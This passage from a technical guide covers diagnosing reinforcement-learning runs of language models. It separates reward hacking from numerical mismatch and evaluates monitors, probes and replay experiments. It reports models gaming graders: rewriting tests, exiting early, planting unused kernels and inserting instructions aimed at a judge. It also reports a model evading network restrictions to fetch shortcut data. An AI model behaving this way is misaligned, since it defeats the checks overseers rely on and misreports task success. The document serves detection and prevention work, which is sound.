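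Automated readers detect exploits better when they can compare different stages of training. Wang and colleagues gave several such readers the transcripts from the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had learned an exploit, but did not tell them which feature the judge rewarded. A fixed monitor that read each step in isolation missed three of the six exploits. An agent that could compare early and late checkpoints, form a hypothesis and count how often the pattern occurred found all six. Its estimates of when the exploits began were off by 20 steps on average.

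General coding agents also detected all six exploits, but some of their estimates of when an exploit began were far off. One put the onset in the fixed-format run at step 121, when the reference was step 301. An automated reader can therefore correctly detect an exploit and still be unreliable for identifying a clean checkpoint.

The transcript can influence a judge because a judge, unlike a parser that only compares strings, has to interpret the text it is checking. Anthropic reports fewer than ten cases, during early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, in which an earlier version of the model tried to manipulate a judge that had rejected its work by inserting instructions for the judge.

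### What activation probes add

A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, rather than the text itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and sums the results to get a score.

Wu and Tang built such a score from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other doing the task properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two sentences gave a "shortcut direction". In the runs with writable tests, this direction separated exploiting responses from others with an AUC of 0.970. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

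Wu and Tang built the probe without any examples of the exploit, which makes the result impressive. But the exploit in these runs was a rewritten test function, which a simple program can find, so the runs don't show that the probe would catch anything other checks miss. Their description of the penalty for exploits is also puzzling. They say the score it uses comes from the activations at the last token of the prompt, but all responses in a group share the same prompt, so this score would be identical for all of them and couldn't separate an exploit from an honest solution.

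A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct compared a linear probe with simpler checks. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions, but the grader also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this loophole by itself. The experimenter then put the wrong value in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied it, and made the expressions longer. Within about five steps, the model copied the hint in every response.

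The probe then detected the exploit with an AUC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the hint gave the right result every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning. When the grader also required written steps, the model learned to do the arithmetic rather than disguise the copied answer, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

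These were single runs of a very small model on one artificial task, but they suggest that if a program can verify the answer, it can usually detect the exploit more easily than a probe can. Probes are more useful when there is no reliable check, as in open-ended writing, but good performance on prepared examples may not last. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a probe for invented facts in biographies caught 68% of the exploits in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

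### How Anthropic reviews training transcripts

For its review of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut the task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The summarizing tool also flagged about 0.2% of episodes for a broader behaviour, gaining more access to the environment than the task allowed.

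Manual reading alone is unlikely to find behaviour this rare. A person would have to read about 6,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt, and about 30,000 for the same chance of seeing a successful one. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 30 successes. Automated summaries make a sample of that size practical, but they can leave out the detail that would reveal an exploit. The model that wrote the summaries had also described the version-history exploit as routine in the test by Zhong and colleagues. The published rates may therefore be too low, particularly for exploits that look like normal work.

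Deployment rates cannot replace training rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, make up less than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use. The Mythos figures count training episodes, each of which may contain many completions. If each episode has 20 completions and one in 2,000 episodes contains a single attempt, the rate per completion is 0.0025%. The incentives also differ, because a training episode gives the policy a reward to exploit.

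### Reading without the score

A reader who knows that a response earned full marks may look for reasons it deserved them, or may see an exploit in ordinary text if they already suspect one. The CHERRL experiment offers slight evidence that knowing the score doesn't help. When Wang and colleagues showed the fixed monitor the training reward, it still missed the same three runs. Its estimates of the onset in the other three got worse, with the total error growing from 217 to 300 steps. With only three runs, this could be chance, and the more successful agent could also see the reward.

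Readers can avoid the problem by reading in two passes. In the first, they see the prompt and the response but not the score, the training step or the group the transcript came from. They note whether the response does the task and describe anything odd in their own words. In the second, they add the hidden information and look for responses that scored well without doing the task. Mixing in the early random sample shows how often readers find something suspicious in text from before the reward changed.

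## What does replaying a checkpoint prove?

Curves, scores and transcripts come from a run in which many things changed at once. A replay repeats part of that run from saved weights or responses with only one factor changed, so a different result suggests that this factor caused the difference.

### Four replays in order of cost

Rescoring takes the least compute of any replay, and it needs no model if the grader is a script. The engineer runs saved responses from before and after the anomaly through a repaired grader. If the policy exploited the old grader, the late responses' scores drop far more than the early ones'. The early responses serve as a baseline because the repaired grader may be stricter about everything. The engineer can also run the same responses through the old grader again. If the scores change although the text and the grader's code are the same, something like a timeout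 affected the original scores.

Recomputing the log-probabilities of the saved tokens takes one pass through the model and generates no new text. The trainer does this at higher precision, usually FP32 (32-bit floating point), and the engineer compares the results with the values that the trainer and the engine originally logged. If the engine's values are much further from the FP32 results than the trainer's are, the engine is more likely the source of the gap.

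The choice of weights affects this comparison. Trainers usually accumulate updates in FP32 master weights and round them to BF16 for the engine. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured an average difference of about 0.01 per token between trainer and engine. On mathematics problems, the difference between the master weights and their rounded copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.16. An engineer can isolate errors in the arithmetic by computing in FP32 with the rounded weights.

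Resampling generates new responses from saved weights with a slower, exact engine such as VeXact. The reward returns to normal if engine errors only distorted the text, but an exploit remains because the policy itself favors it. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes the work of building an exact engine, which included checking every kernel call in the forward pass and writing matching operations for computing gradients.

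The engineer must also load the weights that the engine used. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the saved FP32 master could score 12 to 50 points below the rounded copy that generated the training data. Resampling from the master would show a drop in quality that never happened during the run.

Resuming from a checkpoint means restarting training from before the anomaly with one factor changed, such as the engine or the grader. Some branches should restart with no changes, since the anomaly might not recur even then. The learning rate is a poor factor to change, because lowering it delays exploits as well as preventing oversized steps.

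| Replay | Exploit | Optimization pathology | Real learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore with a repaired grader | Late responses lose most of their gain | Scores barely change | Scores barely change |
| Recompute at higher precision | Usual gap | Large gap if numerics are at fault, usual gap if steps were too large | Usual gap |
| Resample with an exact engine | Same exploit | Reward recovers if only the sampling was wrong | Same reward |
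| Resume with the update repaired | Exploit returns | Anomaly does not return | Gain returns |
| Resume with the grader repaired | Exploit does not spread | Anomaly returns | Gain returns |

### Damaged weights stay damaged

Suppose the reward falls from 0.70 to 0.30, and resampling from the latest checkpoint with an exact engine gives 0.31. This shows only that engine errors aren't lowering the reward now. Numerical error may still have contributed to the fall by corrupting the updates for hundreds of steps. Resampling wouldn't detect this, because an exact engine samples from whatever policy those updates produced.

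To test whether numerical errors caused the damage, the engineer has to resume training from an earlier checkpoint with the exact engine. If the reward stays near 0.70 while branches that keep the original engine collapse again, numerical error was the cause.

The checkpoint has to come from before the damage began, which can be earlier than the fall in reward. The mixture-of-experts run in the VeXact comparison improved for 280 steps with vLLM before it degraded. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* reports that runs that eventually collapsed consistently showed a growing mismatch beforehand. A checkpoint from before the mismatch began to grow is therefore safer than the last one with a good reward.

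Exploits also persist in the weights, so if training continues from a late checkpoint with a repaired grader, the policy keeps producing the exploit until the updates make it rarer. When every response in a group uses the exploit, they all fail under the repaired grader, and the group provides no signal for unlearning it.

### An invented incident

A model is learning to write programs, and its reward rises from 0.45 at step 400 to 0.80 at step 430. The engineers have both checkpoints and 2,000 responses from each. They notice that the grader also passes programs that exit before the tests run, so they write a repaired version that requires a result from every test. They consider four hypotheses:

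- **Exploit.** The policy has learned to exit early.
- **Optimization pathology.** The engine's servers had been missing part of each weight update, and their outdated policy scored only 0.45. They restarted one by one between steps 400 and 430 and loaded the complete weights. According to NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, incomplete weight updates can make the log-probability gap grow during training.
- **Real learning.** The model has become better at programming.
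- **Grader fault.** A software update reached the grading machines over the same 30 steps and made them count timeouts as passes. The policy has not changed.

The table gives the reward each hypothesis predicts, alongside the invented result. The third row gives log-probability gaps instead of rewards, and these gaps are normally about 0.01 in this run.

| Replay | Exploit | Pathology | Learning | Grader fault | Result |
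|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore step-430 responses, repaired grader | Far below 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Rescore step-400 responses, current grader | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Recompute at steps 400 and 430 | Usual at both | Large, then usual | Usual at both | Usual at both | 0.011 and 0.012 |
| Resample step-400 weights, exact engine, repaired grader | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
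| Resume from step 400, exact engine, current grader | Rises to 0.80 | Starts near 0.80 | Rises to 0.80 | Starts near 0.80 | Rises to 0.77–0.81 in four runs |
| Resume from step 400, repaired grader | Stays near 0.45 | Starts near 0.80 | Rises to 0.80 | Stays near 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 in four runs |

Reward in four unchanged branches also rises to about 0.80. Only the exploit hypothesis fits every result. At step 430, the current grader passes 80% of responses and the repaired grader passes 39%, so at least 41% earned their reward without passing the tests. The repaired grader passes 44% of the step-400 responses, so about 1% of those earned their reward without passing. Between the two steps, the share of responses that passed the tests fell from 44% to 39%.

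Rescoring alone would have identified the exploit. The repaired grader's score of 0.39 is inconsistent with both learning and the pathology, and the unchanged score of the step-400 responses is inconsistent with a grader fault. Resuming training also shows that closing the loophole prevents the jump. If the repaired grader had given 0.80, recomputing could have distinguished learning from the pathology, because a large gap at step 400 is expected only under the pathology. A loophole shared by both graders would also have been a possible explanation.

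### ServiceNow's engine upgrade

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes how ServiceNow's engineers used a reference run to find several faults at once. They upgraded vLLM in their training software, PipelineRL, from version 0.8.5 to 0.18.1, which replaced the old engine, V0, with a rewritten one, V1. They then ran the same training job with both versions. In the V1 run, the trainer's log-probabilities and the reward soon diverged from those in the V0 run, and the difference was clearest in the clip fraction.

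They grouped the possible causes into three kinds:

- A semantic mismatch means that the engine's log-probabilities describe a different distribution from the one the trainer expects.
- An inference-path mismatch means that caching, scheduling or other settings make the engine process the same prompts differently.
- An objective mismatch means that the engine works as intended, but the training formula has to correct for stale data or remaining differences.

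The team suspected an objective mismatch too early. They made progress by looking for faults in the engine first:

1. By default, V1 returned log-probabilities from before temperature scaling and filtering, while the trainer expected those of the distribution V1 had sampled from. Changing this setting brought the average ratio very close to 1, but the training curves still differed.
2. V1's defaults for caching repeated text and for scheduling differed from the V0 setup. A cached result can survive a weight update, so that part of a response depends on old weights. The team turned off this caching and asynchronous scheduling.
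3. They made V1 load new weights the way V0 had, by pausing, loading and continuing without clearing its cached state. The engine's weights then lagged less behind the trainer's late in the run.
4. The trainer computed the model's final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32. Once V1 did the same, its reward followed the V0 curve.

The team had considered importance weighting, but it could have compensated for the wrong log-probabilities and hidden the fault. In a separate test, the mismatch remained even with batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for any batch size.

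The fixes were cumulative, so we can't tell how much each of the last three contributed. Matching V0 is also weaker evidence than matching an exact engine, because V0 kept cached state across weight updates.

An engineer can also use a replay to discard an explanation. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, developers of another library, prime-rl, describe a drop in reward after an upgrade. They suspected a change in how vLLM exported log-probabilities, but undoing part of that change did not seem to affect the reward.

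### A reward that leaves little room for an exploit

In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) debugged Hugging Face's training library with a reward equal to minus the response length in tokens. This reward is hard to exploit, and the best response is one that ends immediately. Any working algorithm should teach a model to do this within a few steps, but their 0.6-billion-parameter model didn't learn it.

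The trainer computed in FP32 and the engine in BF16. Changing only the engine to FP32 solved the problem, as did changing only the trainer's arithmetic to BF16. The mismatch in precision was therefore the cause, but it could have kept the model from learning in several ways.

The Hugging Face team ran each batch through the trainer a second time in BF16. The FP32 and BF16 log-probabilities differed by 0.076 per token on average. This difference entered the clipped ratio because the denominator came from the engine.

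| Explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The new asynchronous code is faulty | Repeat with the established synchronous trainer | Ruled out, since the same pattern appeared |
| FP32 gradients are wrong for a BF16 policy | Keep those gradients, but remove the precision gap from the ratio | Ruled out, since the model learned |
| The gap distorts how much each token counts | Compare the average weights of tokens | Ruled out, since they were about −0.24 with and without the gap |
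| The gap drowns out real policy changes | Compare the sizes of the two | Partly confirmed, mainly in the first few steps |
| BF16 rounding discards small updates | Count the weights that change | Confirmed as a separate fault when the trainer stores its weights in BF16 |
| The gap triggers needless clipping | Keep the gap, but raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 10 | Confirmed, since the model learned |

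Suppose the policy has not changed, but the precision gap for one token is 0.25. The ratio is then $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28, so clipping removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive. Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. At step 3, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens in the failing run and 1.0% in a run with matching precision.

A replay can miss the cause if it omits part of the update. The first analysis of the gradient left out clipping, which made the gap look nearly harmless. The cosine similarity between the gradients with and without the gap was above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. With clipping included, the similarity to a clean gradient fell to about 0.55.

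These were 100-step runs of a small model, and the gap between FP32 and BF16 is larger than the usual gap between two BF16 programs. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 10 was a useful test, but on harder tasks it would remove protection against oversized updates.

### Switching from BF16 to FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* describes the best-known intervention on precision, which was to switch both the trainer and the inference engine from BF16 to FP16. FP16 spaces its values more finely than BF16 but covers a narrower range.

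They first made a set of problems on which failure would be informative. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and they kept the 1,460 problems that it solved in 20–80% of attempts. Since the model already solves each of these some of the time, a sound training method should approach 100% accuracy. With BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in the verl library and 84% in the Oat library, then declined. With FP16, training accuracy reached about 99%.

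Several controls support the result:

- The same pattern in two libraries makes a bug in either one an unlikely explanation.
- Before training, the model scored 50.4% in BF16 and 50.6% in FP16 on one set of competition problems. FP16 therefore doesn't simply make the model better at mathematics.
- A BF16 trainer with an FP32 engine was also stable, although generation took nearly three times as long. BF16 training alone was therefore not enough to cause the collapse.
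- FP16 also helped in a mixture-of-experts model, a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a model from another family.

The intervention changes one setting, which affects more than the mismatch. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, trained the same model on the same problems. Their BF16 runs collapsed only when vLLM used the TorchInductor compiler to optimize its code. Turning the optimizations off prevented the collapse and made each step less than 2% slower.

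They then made the trainer's and engine's log-probabilities identical bit for bit. The model still learned in fewer steps with FP16, so the mismatch can't explain all of FP16's advantage.

Their explanation is that small updates disappear when the software rounds the master weights. At the median weight size of 0.025, a BF16 weight changes only after the master weight has moved by about $6.1\times10^{-5}$, which takes about 61 optimizer steps of about $10^{-6}$ in the same direction. The FP16 threshold is $7.6\times10^{-6}$, or about 8 steps. After the first four optimizer steps, 9.21% of the FP16 weights had changed, but only 1.16% of the BF16 weights had.

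Gao and Gao tested this effect with logic puzzles. When the engine used the unrounded weights, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84 after one optimizer step. With ordinary rounding to BF16, it was still 0.19 after three steps. A trainer and engine that use the same rounded weights can therefore agree closely even when those weights don't yet reflect most of the learning.

Both groups replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average. Using this method, Nazemi and colleagues matched FP16's reward curve in BF16. Both groups also found that the trainer has to use the same randomly rounded weights as the engine.

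Other results with FP16 vary:

- As noted earlier, the FP16 run in *Beyond Precision* collapsed much like the BF16 one.
- In *Relax* (2026), switching a 4-billion-parameter model to FP16 cut the log-probability gap from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and sped up early learning. The final rewards differed by less than 0.03.
- In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy rose instead of collapsing after a switch to FP16, but the experimenters had also fixed a rounding problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the format.
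- Nazemi and colleagues saw frequent numerical overflows when they tried FP16 on a 397-billion-parameter model. Each overflow skips an update.

LMSYS (2026) reports that lower-precision formats gave nearly the same reward curves as BF16 in a 30-billion-parameter model. It stresses that the trainer and engine must follow the same precision rules, so agreement between them may matter more than the number of bits.

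If a collapsing run recovers after a switch to FP16, the engineer has a remedy but doesn't yet know whether it worked by reducing the mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine or by keeping small weight updates from being rounded away. Resuming in BF16 with an inference engine that matches the trainer exactly would test the mismatch separately.

### What can spoil a replay

Many GPU kernels are nondeterministic, so a resumed run can differ from the original even when nothing has changed. One different token leads to a different response, a different update and soon a different policy. When Gao and Gao repeated one run with the same seed, the repeat's accuracy fell to 0.34 in its last 15 steps, while the three other runs with that method ended at 0.62–0.70. A fair test of a change therefore compares changed and unchanged branches resumed from the same checkpoint, rather than comparing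 the changed branches with the original curve.

Some checkpoints save the weights but not Adam's running averages, which can disturb a resumed run. After a reset, Adam's first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate. If the gradients are mostly noise, an ordinary step with typical settings is only about 0.23 times the learning rate, so the first step is more than four times the usual size. A reset can also fix a run by erasing the effects of an earlier gradient spike, and the engineer may mistake this for an effect of the new engine. Resetting the optimizer in the unchanged branches as well reveals both effects. If the checkpoint lacks the FP32 master weights, the resumed run also loses the small updates that had not yet changed the rounded copy.

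In asynchronous training, the order of the data depends on which responses finish first. A slower, exact engine changes that order and may also increase the age of the data, so the replay changes more than one factor. Engineers can avoid this by resuming every branch synchronously, provided the anomaly still appears in the unchanged branches. If it doesn't, the asynchronous setup may be part of the cause.

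Each branch also has to run long enough, because the onset of an exploit varies widely between runs. If the unchanged branches take anywhere from 20 to 60 steps to show the anomaly, a changed branch that stays clean for 30 steps proves little. The engineer should continue the runs until most of the unchanged branches show the anomaly.

The number of seeds needed depends on how often the anomaly recurs. If it appears in all three unchanged branches and none of three changed ones, the probability of a split this clear occurring by chance is 5%. For the same split with four branches of each kind, as in the invented incident, the probability is about 1.4%. If the anomaly recurs in only three of five unchanged branches and none of five changed ones, the probability is about 8%. Five of eight against none of eight lowers it to 1.3% but requires sixteen resumed runs.

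## What if both faults are present, or one produces the other?

A run can have both faults, so repairing one may not fix it. A likelihood ratio between an optimization pathology and an exploit is therefore only a partial guide, because it treats them as competing explanations. Suppose 20% of runs have a pathology, 30% have an exploit, the two occur independently, and either one disturbs the reward curve. Then 44% of runs have a disturbed curve, and 45% of those have a pathology. If an engineer finds an exploit in one of them, the probability that it also has a pathology falls from 45% to 20%, the rate among all runs. If one fault tends to produce the other, the probability falls less than that or even rises.

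### A run with both faults

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to write GPU kernels. The model receives a PyTorch program and has to return a faster version that uses Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. It gets three attempts, with feedback after each. An incorrect program scores 0. A correct one scores 1 plus its speedup over the original, with the speedup capped at 3.

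The exploit was to include a kernel that the program never calls. An earlier system, AutoTriton, gave no reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel, but a complete kernel can carry that marker and still go unused. In one example, the program also skipped the real computation in its default mode, which made it look very fast. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which Triton kernels ran, and counted a program as incorrect if none did.

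With this check, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's programs that used the exploit fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3% on one part of the KernelBench benchmark. The model already used the exploit when reinforcement learning began, and the check removed the reward for it. Without the check in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of correct programs at least as fast as the original stopped improving after about 50 steps. The experimenters applied the check when evaluating the versions trained with and without it, so the exploit could not inflate this rate.

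Training was also unstable with the check on, with unusually high entropy, gradient norm and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the sampled text is under the model). The team suspected training-inference mismatch and began to discard responses for which the trainer's and the engine's probabilities differed too much. This method, called mismatch rejection sampling, keeps a response only if the geometric mean of its mismatch ratios is between 0.999 and 1.001 and no token's ratio is below 0.0001. Because the first condition uses a mean, small gaps can still add up in a long response.

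Rejection sampling steadied all three readings, but the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as the original still levelled off. Many of these programs sped up only a trivial step. In one of them, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Such a program passes the execution check because its kernel does run. The team then added the kernel's share of GPU time to the reward and filtered out responses where that share was low. More programs reached the 1.2 threshold, and training became even steadier.

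| | No rejection sampling | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Check off | Progress stops after about 50 steps | Not tested |
| Check on | Progress continues, but entropy, gradient norm and perplexity are high | The three readings settle, but large speedups remain rare |

The instability also appeared with the exploit check on, so it can't have depended on leaving the exploit unchecked. Rejection sampling doesn't change the scores. The most natural reading is therefore that the two faults are separate. But the table is missing one run, and without it we can't tell whether an unchecked exploit makes the mismatch worse, or how much of the early plateau came from instability. The last step also makes the faults harder to separate, because a new reward and a filter on program quality stabilized the same curves that engineers read as signs of numerical trouble.

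### A sound grader and a spurious objective

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* describes a case between a numerical fault and a reward exploit. The grader is correct, but the optimizer receives a distorted version of the objective, so it optimizes for the distortion as well as the task.

Each token contributes $X_{i,t}=r_{i,t}A_i/(G\,L_i)$ to the objective, where $L_i$ is the length of the response and the other symbols are those of the GRPO formula. These contributions should be averaged over text from the trainer's policy. Because the engine generates the text, each token turns up too often or too rarely, by a factor of $1/\rho_{i,t}$, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the mismatch ratio. This factor averages to 1 over the trainer's possible next tokens, so the error in the objective reduces to a covariance:

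$$J'\approx J+\sum_{i,t}\text{Cov}\big(X_{i,t},\,1/\rho_{i,t}\big)$$

Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If A contributes +1 and B contributes −1, the correct average is 0, but the engine's samples average 0.2, which is also the covariance. The extra term favors tokens that the engine samples too often in successful responses, whether or not those tokens helped.

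Any rule that changes the weight of individual tokens adds a similar term. Clipping sets some weights to zero, so it adds one even when the trainer and the engine agree perfectly.

The mismatch ratio is a fixed number during each update, so the gradient doesn't point directly toward a larger mismatch, and the word "hacking" may suggest that it does. The paper claims that many slightly misdirected updates move the weights into regions where the mismatch between the two programs is larger. Only experiments can settle whether this happens, and most of the paper's tests use Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch of mathematics problems.

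The first test weighted each token by its mismatch ratio, up to a cap. This corrects the objective but leaves the two programs unchanged. The gap still grew, but much more slowly, so the distorted objective probably caused part of the growth.

The next test varied the upper limit of the clipping band. Clipping should protect a run from oversized steps, yet the gap grew faster when clipping was stronger:

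| Clipping | Permitted band | Clipped at step 400 | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by token | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.13% | Slowest of the three token-level runs |
| Medium, by token | 0.8 to 1.24 | 0.28% | Faster |
| Strong, by token | 0.8 to 1.20 | 0.35% | Fastest |
| By response (GSPO) | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 8.5% | No abnormal growth |

GSPO clipped far more and had no such growth, which suggests that uneven treatment of tokens within a response matters more than the amount of clipping. But GSPO also computes its ratios differently, and the comparison includes only three token-level settings. Raising the upper limit also tends to raise entropy, and less certain text usually has larger gaps, so this side effect would have weakened the observed pattern.

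The strongest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately added a distortion. The experimenters took the stable GSPO setup and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. In each case the gap began to grow, fastest with the largest factor, and the model's performance declined and didn't recover. The gap also grew when they set the weight of these tokens to zero. Larger updates can't easily explain both results, since zeroing the weights removes part of the gradient.

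In a control run, each token received an independent random weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gap did not grow abnormally. A systematic change of 20% was therefore harmful when random changes of similar size were not. *Beyond Precision* attributes the growing gap to gradient noise, which in its analysis includes both bias and variance. The control suggests that bias is the cause, at least in this model.

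These tests show that systematically distorting token weights can widen the gap while the grader and the engine stay the same. They don't show that ordinary clipping widens it in the same way, because clipping affected at most 0.35% of tokens in the measured steps, while the injected weights applied to every improbable token. Under ordinary token-level clipping, the standard deviation of the mismatch ratios also rose by only 2% in a dense model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of updates.

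The paper also proposes a feedback loop. The engine tends to sample tokens that it overrates, and this bias is strongest among improbable tokens. A larger gap therefore distorts the token weights further, which enlarges the gap. As evidence, the paper reports that returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't prevent the collapse. But that would also happen without a feedback loop if the original cause was still present after the restart.

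An engineer would struggle to recognize this fault from transcripts because there is no loophole to find. In one of the injection runs, the gap was already growing noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal.

### A collapse that the teacher rewarded

The reverse confusion can arise in on-policy distillation, in which a small student model learns from a teacher model's opinion of the student's own text. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. The advantage of a token is

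$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the advantage is about 0.41. The teacher acts as the grader, and no program checks the answer during training.

Some of these runs collapse into endless repetition, which looks like numerical damage. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful pair of models with a pair that collapses. In the collapsing pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve mathematics problems for 100 rounds of sampling. These are the results on three years of AIME competition problems:

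| | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss and the advantage converged as smoothly as in the successful pair. Accuracy also rose a little, so anyone comparing training reward with accuracy would have concluded that the model was learning. A smooth loss doesn't rule out a numerical fault, as the vLLM run with normal KL estimates and a falling reward shows. The experimenters therefore needed evidence about what the teacher rewarded.

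They took responses the student wrote before distillation, ranked them by average teacher advantage and split them into ten equal groups. In the successful pair, the groups with higher advantages had more correct answers and shorter responses. In the collapsing pair, the highest groups had almost no correct answers and far more truncation and repetition. One response in the top group repeated the fragment "T 10" 2,043 times until it reached the limit. The teacher almost never wrote such text itself, so how well it solved problems was a poor guide to how reliably it graded responses.

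The experimenters made this ranking before any update, so an optimization fault could not have created the teacher's preference. To measure how far training moved the student toward that preference, Cui and colleagues compared the changes in negative log-likelihood for the teacher's most preferred 10% of responses and its least preferred 10%. The difference reached about 26 in the collapsing pair and 0.07 in the successful one. The collapse was an exploit because the student had learned what the teacher rewarded.

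*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that training can favor long responses partly because redundant tokens dilute the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong step lowers the total advantage by 5 and all other tokens contribute zero, the average per token is −0.005 in a response of 1,000 tokens and about −0.0006 in one of 8,000.

To test their explanation, Cui and colleagues masked truncated and failed responses out of the loss and kept the teacher, the data and the optimizer settings the same. Length and repetition rose at first and then recovered. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 13.2% with masking and 10.2% without it. With two larger teachers, masking raised the average by 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points.

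Masking alone would not have identified the cause. It removes the longest responses, where small numerical gaps add up the most, so it could also help against a numerical mismatch. It also left only about 10% of responses affecting the update. Masking a random 90% would show how much of the benefit came from training on less text. The ranking before training is better evidence for an exploit, and the masking test also shows that the collapse depends on continuing to train on the masked responses.

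A simpler fault, mismatched stop tokens, may also contribute. According to *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), student and teacher can use different tokens to end a response, and this alone is enough to produce runaway length. The teacher assigns low probability to the student's stop token, so training makes the student less likely to stop. *SimpleOPD* (2026), which treats length explosion as training instability, proposes two remedies, one of which is masking special tokens. A response that runs to the length limit avoids the penalty for the stop token, which could raise its place in the ranking by Cui and colleagues. Repeating the ranking without the final token would show how much of the teacher's preference remains.

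### Can an exploit cause instability?

An exploit most plausibly leads to instability through response length. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in distillation. The objective favors long, repetitive responses, truncated responses come to dominate the training data, and the gradients become biased. Training then becomes severely unstable, and validation performance falls sharply. Keeping the student near a reference model and mixing other responses into its training data improved performance by 7.2% on average.

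In this account, the exploit comes first, but the evidence for that order is limited. Luo and colleagues report that truncation and repetition surged at the same time, and Cui and colleagues saw a similar collapse even though training converged smoothly. A reward that favors long text may be enough to ruin the responses without the optimizer becoming unstable.

*Beyond Precision* offers evidence for the other step, from longer responses to collapse. Longer responses preceded the collapse in its runs, and they also raise its bound on the gradient error. But nothing in those runs indicates that the longer responses were exploits, and they may have contained more useful reasoning. No experiment has followed a known exploit through longer responses to a larger gap and a collapse.

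### Can instability help a policy find an exploit?

There is less evidence that numerical faults produce reward exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies wrong answers that a grader accepts and finds that the size of the optimizer's steps can determine whether they become more or less common. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it depends on the weights that prompts share. This shows that optimizer settings affect exploitation, but not that a malfunctioning optimizer promotes it, because training still converged at the learning rates the paper compares.

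A numerical fault may also lead to an exploit more directly. Under the advantage formula, an exploit gains most when no honest solutions also earn reward, so if the fault damages the model's ability to solve the task, an exploit that needs less skill could take over. But the same fault could prevent exploitation, since many exploits require coherent code or a precise format. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

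An experiment could test both directions by running every combination of two graders and two engines. One grader would have a planted loophole, as in CHERRL, and the other would be sound. One engine would match the trainer exactly, and the other would be an ordinary one. If the exploit worsens the mismatch, the mismatch in runs with the ordinary engine should grow faster when the loophole is present. If the mismatch helps the policy find the exploit, then in runs with the loophole, the exploit should start sooner with the ordinary engine than with the matched one. Each combination would need many runs, because the start of an exploit varies so much between runs.

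### Should "exploit" include gains from numerical artifacts?

The argument for a broader definition is that in both cases the optimizer increases the quantity it is given, which differs from what the engineers wanted. In an injection run, the experimenters tracked an approximation of the spurious term and saw it grow during training, much as the reward for an exploit grows. A broader definition would also help engineers remember that the objective can be wrong even when the grader is sound.

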